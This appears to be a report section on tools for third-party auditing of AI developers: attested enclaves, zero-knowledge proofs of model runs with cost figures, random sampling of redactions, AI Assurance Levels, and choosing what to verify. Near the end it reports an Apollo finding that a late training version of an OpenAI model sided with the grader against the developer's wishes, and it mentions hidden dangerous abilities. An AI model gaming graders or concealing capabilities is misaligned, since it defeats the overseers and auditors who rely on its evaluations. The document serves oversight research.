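A forum post called *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting an open AI model inside the enclave as the auditor, to check a developer's internal practices repeatedly. The model could read every redacted passage and release only a verdict on whether each redaction fits its stated reason. The attestation would prove which model gave the verdict and which instructions it followed, but not that the model judged well or that the developer had given it the complete report.

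### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to prove to a friend who can't tell the colours apart that the balls differ, without revealing which is red. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls differ, you will always answer correctly. If they are the same, you can only guess, and you have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend is almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

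Proofs about AI models apply the same idea to arithmetic. The developer first commits to the weights, then runs the model, translates the calculation into a very large set of equations, and answers random challenges about them. A false calculation would almost certainly fail. Unlike an enclave, this method requires no trust in a chip or its manufacturer.

The drawback of these tools is the computation they require, which has fallen quickly but varies greatly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested small GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor. Solberg built a system for graphics chips and describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic. For training, *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an already trained model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers parts of ordinary training.

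| Source | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | A run on 16 tokens | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, testing the older system zkLLM | One complete run | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| Solberg, own system, not zero-knowledge | A run on 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds |
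| Solberg, on FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
| *VeriLoRA* | The main calculations of fine-tuning | OPT-13B | 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A 512-token piece of training | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and the statements differ, and some figures in the last row are estimates from smaller measurements. But they show that a proof about a single answer from a fairly large model is now affordable. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, a developer could prove that a committed model gave particular answers to a 1,000-question safety test for about $64, in about 26 hours on one chip.

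Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though. Each one reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit. The design needs about 32 bytes of stored data per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

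Proofs about training are much further from practical use. METR had to ask Anthropic whether anyone had trained its model to hide a dangerous ability. To prove the answer cryptographically, Anthropic would have to cover the entire training run. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and zkLLMPoT covers only 512 at a time. A developer could prove a random selection of these pieces, but that might miss a few steps of harmful training. Even a complete proof would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove.

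More fundamentally, these proofs only work for calculations. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a number came from a certain model and a certain test, but not that a redaction is justified. Someone has to read the redacted passage to judge whether it is valuable to a competitor and whether the public needs to read it, because neither can be calculated.

### Checking a random sample

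An auditor who doesn't have time to read every redacted passage can check a random sample. Suppose a developer makes 50 redactions across its reports in a year and 10 are unjustified. If the auditor picks 10 of the 50 at random and reads the hidden text, the chance that all 10 are justified is 40/50 × 39/49 × … × 31/41, or about 8%. The auditor therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction.

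The same calculation gives the chances for other cases:

| Unjustified redactions out of 50 | Auditor reads 5 | Auditor reads 10 | Auditor reads 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | Over 99% |

Sampling is good at detecting a habit of overbroad redaction but poor at catching a single unjustified redaction. If a developer hides one terrible result behind a false reason, an auditor who checks 10 of the 50 redacted passages has an 80% chance of missing it. Even if the auditor finds nothing wrong in those 10, as many as 11 of the 50 could still be unjustified at the usual 95% level of confidence.

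These figures assume that the auditor recognises every unjustified redaction. In the 10-of-50 case, an auditor who recognises only half of them would find at least one about 67% of the time. The US officials who review chemical companies' secrecy claims have decades of practice and a statute to apply, while someone auditing an AI developer would have to judge whether a training method is still valuable to rivals.

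The developer must not choose the sample or change the text after the sample is drawn. A hash tree combined with a public random draw can prevent both. The developer first publishes the tree's root hash, which covers all 50 redacted passages. A public lottery or similar source of random numbers then picks 10, and the developer shows those 10 to the auditor alone. One unjustified redaction could trigger a full review, so the developer would risk much more than having to restore a single paragraph.

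Auditors can also sample logs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends as a safeguard against selective disclosure. But a sample can miss rare events, so finding them calls for a search of all the logs. If each of the three incidents in Anthropic's first review of 141,006 test runs had appeared in just one run, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had only a 20% chance of including any of them.

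### What the auditor must be allowed to publish

A random check helps the public only if the auditor can report what it found. For redactions, the auditor needs permission in advance to publish at least:

- how many redactions there were, how many it read and how it chose them
- how many it considered unjustified, and which reasons the developer had given for those
- whether any hidden passage would change a reader's view of the report's conclusions
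- anything the developer refused to show, and what the auditor couldn't check as a result.

None of this reveals a secret, so confidentiality gives a developer no reason to veto it.

Readers also need information about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things that an evaluation report should state: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the method, the access and resources, how the process was protected from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the reports it examined left out important details such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result.

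When a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as the standards for financial audits allow. An auditor might write that it can't confirm the developer's claim, or assume the worse of two possibilities. This resembles unravelling, except that an expert who knows exactly what the company refused to show makes the inference for the public. Brundage and colleagues also propose a process for settling disputes, since some refusals will have a good reason that the auditor has missed.

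They accept that many readers will see only a summary or a redacted audit report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full one. It seems reasonable to withhold the evidence from those readers, but it would be a problem if the redactions removed the auditor's conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or several years of constant inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish audits by how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions. The readiness dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the higher levels assume heavy investment.

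| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Deeper access to models, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
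| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all relevant records and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, the lowest level, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of them have an interest in demand for these audits because they work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably carry them out. But in describing the levels, they are also frank about how little the current work can establish.

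In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. METR's reviews for Anthropic early that year partly fit this description. METR ran some of its own tests and read unredacted text, which is closer to AAL-2, but it relied on Anthropic's answers for much of the rest and had weeks to do the work.

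METR's access at Anthropic since October could support an AAL-2 audit. Its staff can interview Anthropic employees, read decision records and repeat some of the internal tests. They would also have to confirm that the model they test is the one customers use, and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. An audit under the present terms couldn't reach AAL-3, because that level requires full access to the internals of every model and METR's terms exclude model architecture. Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but the published terms don't show whether its access is broad enough.

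AVERI's test of Gemini used attested hardware, which the framework associates with the highest level, but it covered one small model and didn't examine the company. Strong protection for a test's secrets doesn't make the test a high-assurance audit. An auditor with broad access and a good interviewer can learn a great deal without cryptography.

### Choosing the statement to verify

All of these methods verify only the statement they are given, so even a strong proof is uninformative if the statement is badly chosen. On the invented page, the model raised the novices' score by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. A developer could prove in zero knowledge that the gain was below 50 points, but that would also be true of a model that raised the score to 74%, which most people would find alarming. A proof that the gain was below 20 points would give readers much more information and still hide the exact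 figure.

The technical details of a statement can matter as much as the threshold. Solberg had to replace the usual version of each model with one that uses only whole numbers, because his proofs can't handle ordinary rounding. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. His proof covers the whole-number version, so it applies to a company's product only if the company serves that version. FlashProve doesn't detect when somebody has cut an answer short, because the first half of an answer is also a valid answer. That could matter if the second half contained the dangerous instructions.

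A verified claim can also be about the wrong version of a model. MINT Research describes an Apollo study of an OpenAI model at different stages of its training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An attested test of either version would be accurate but a poor guide to the other. Apollo argues that outside evaluators should examine the training run as well as the finished model, since worrying behaviour may appear partway through and then become harder to see.

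The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose which statement to prove, and nobody should choose it after seeing the result. A regulator or outside evaluator could set the threshold, the model version and the test conditions, and publish a hash of the plan before the test begins. Readers could then tell if the developer later proved a different statement.
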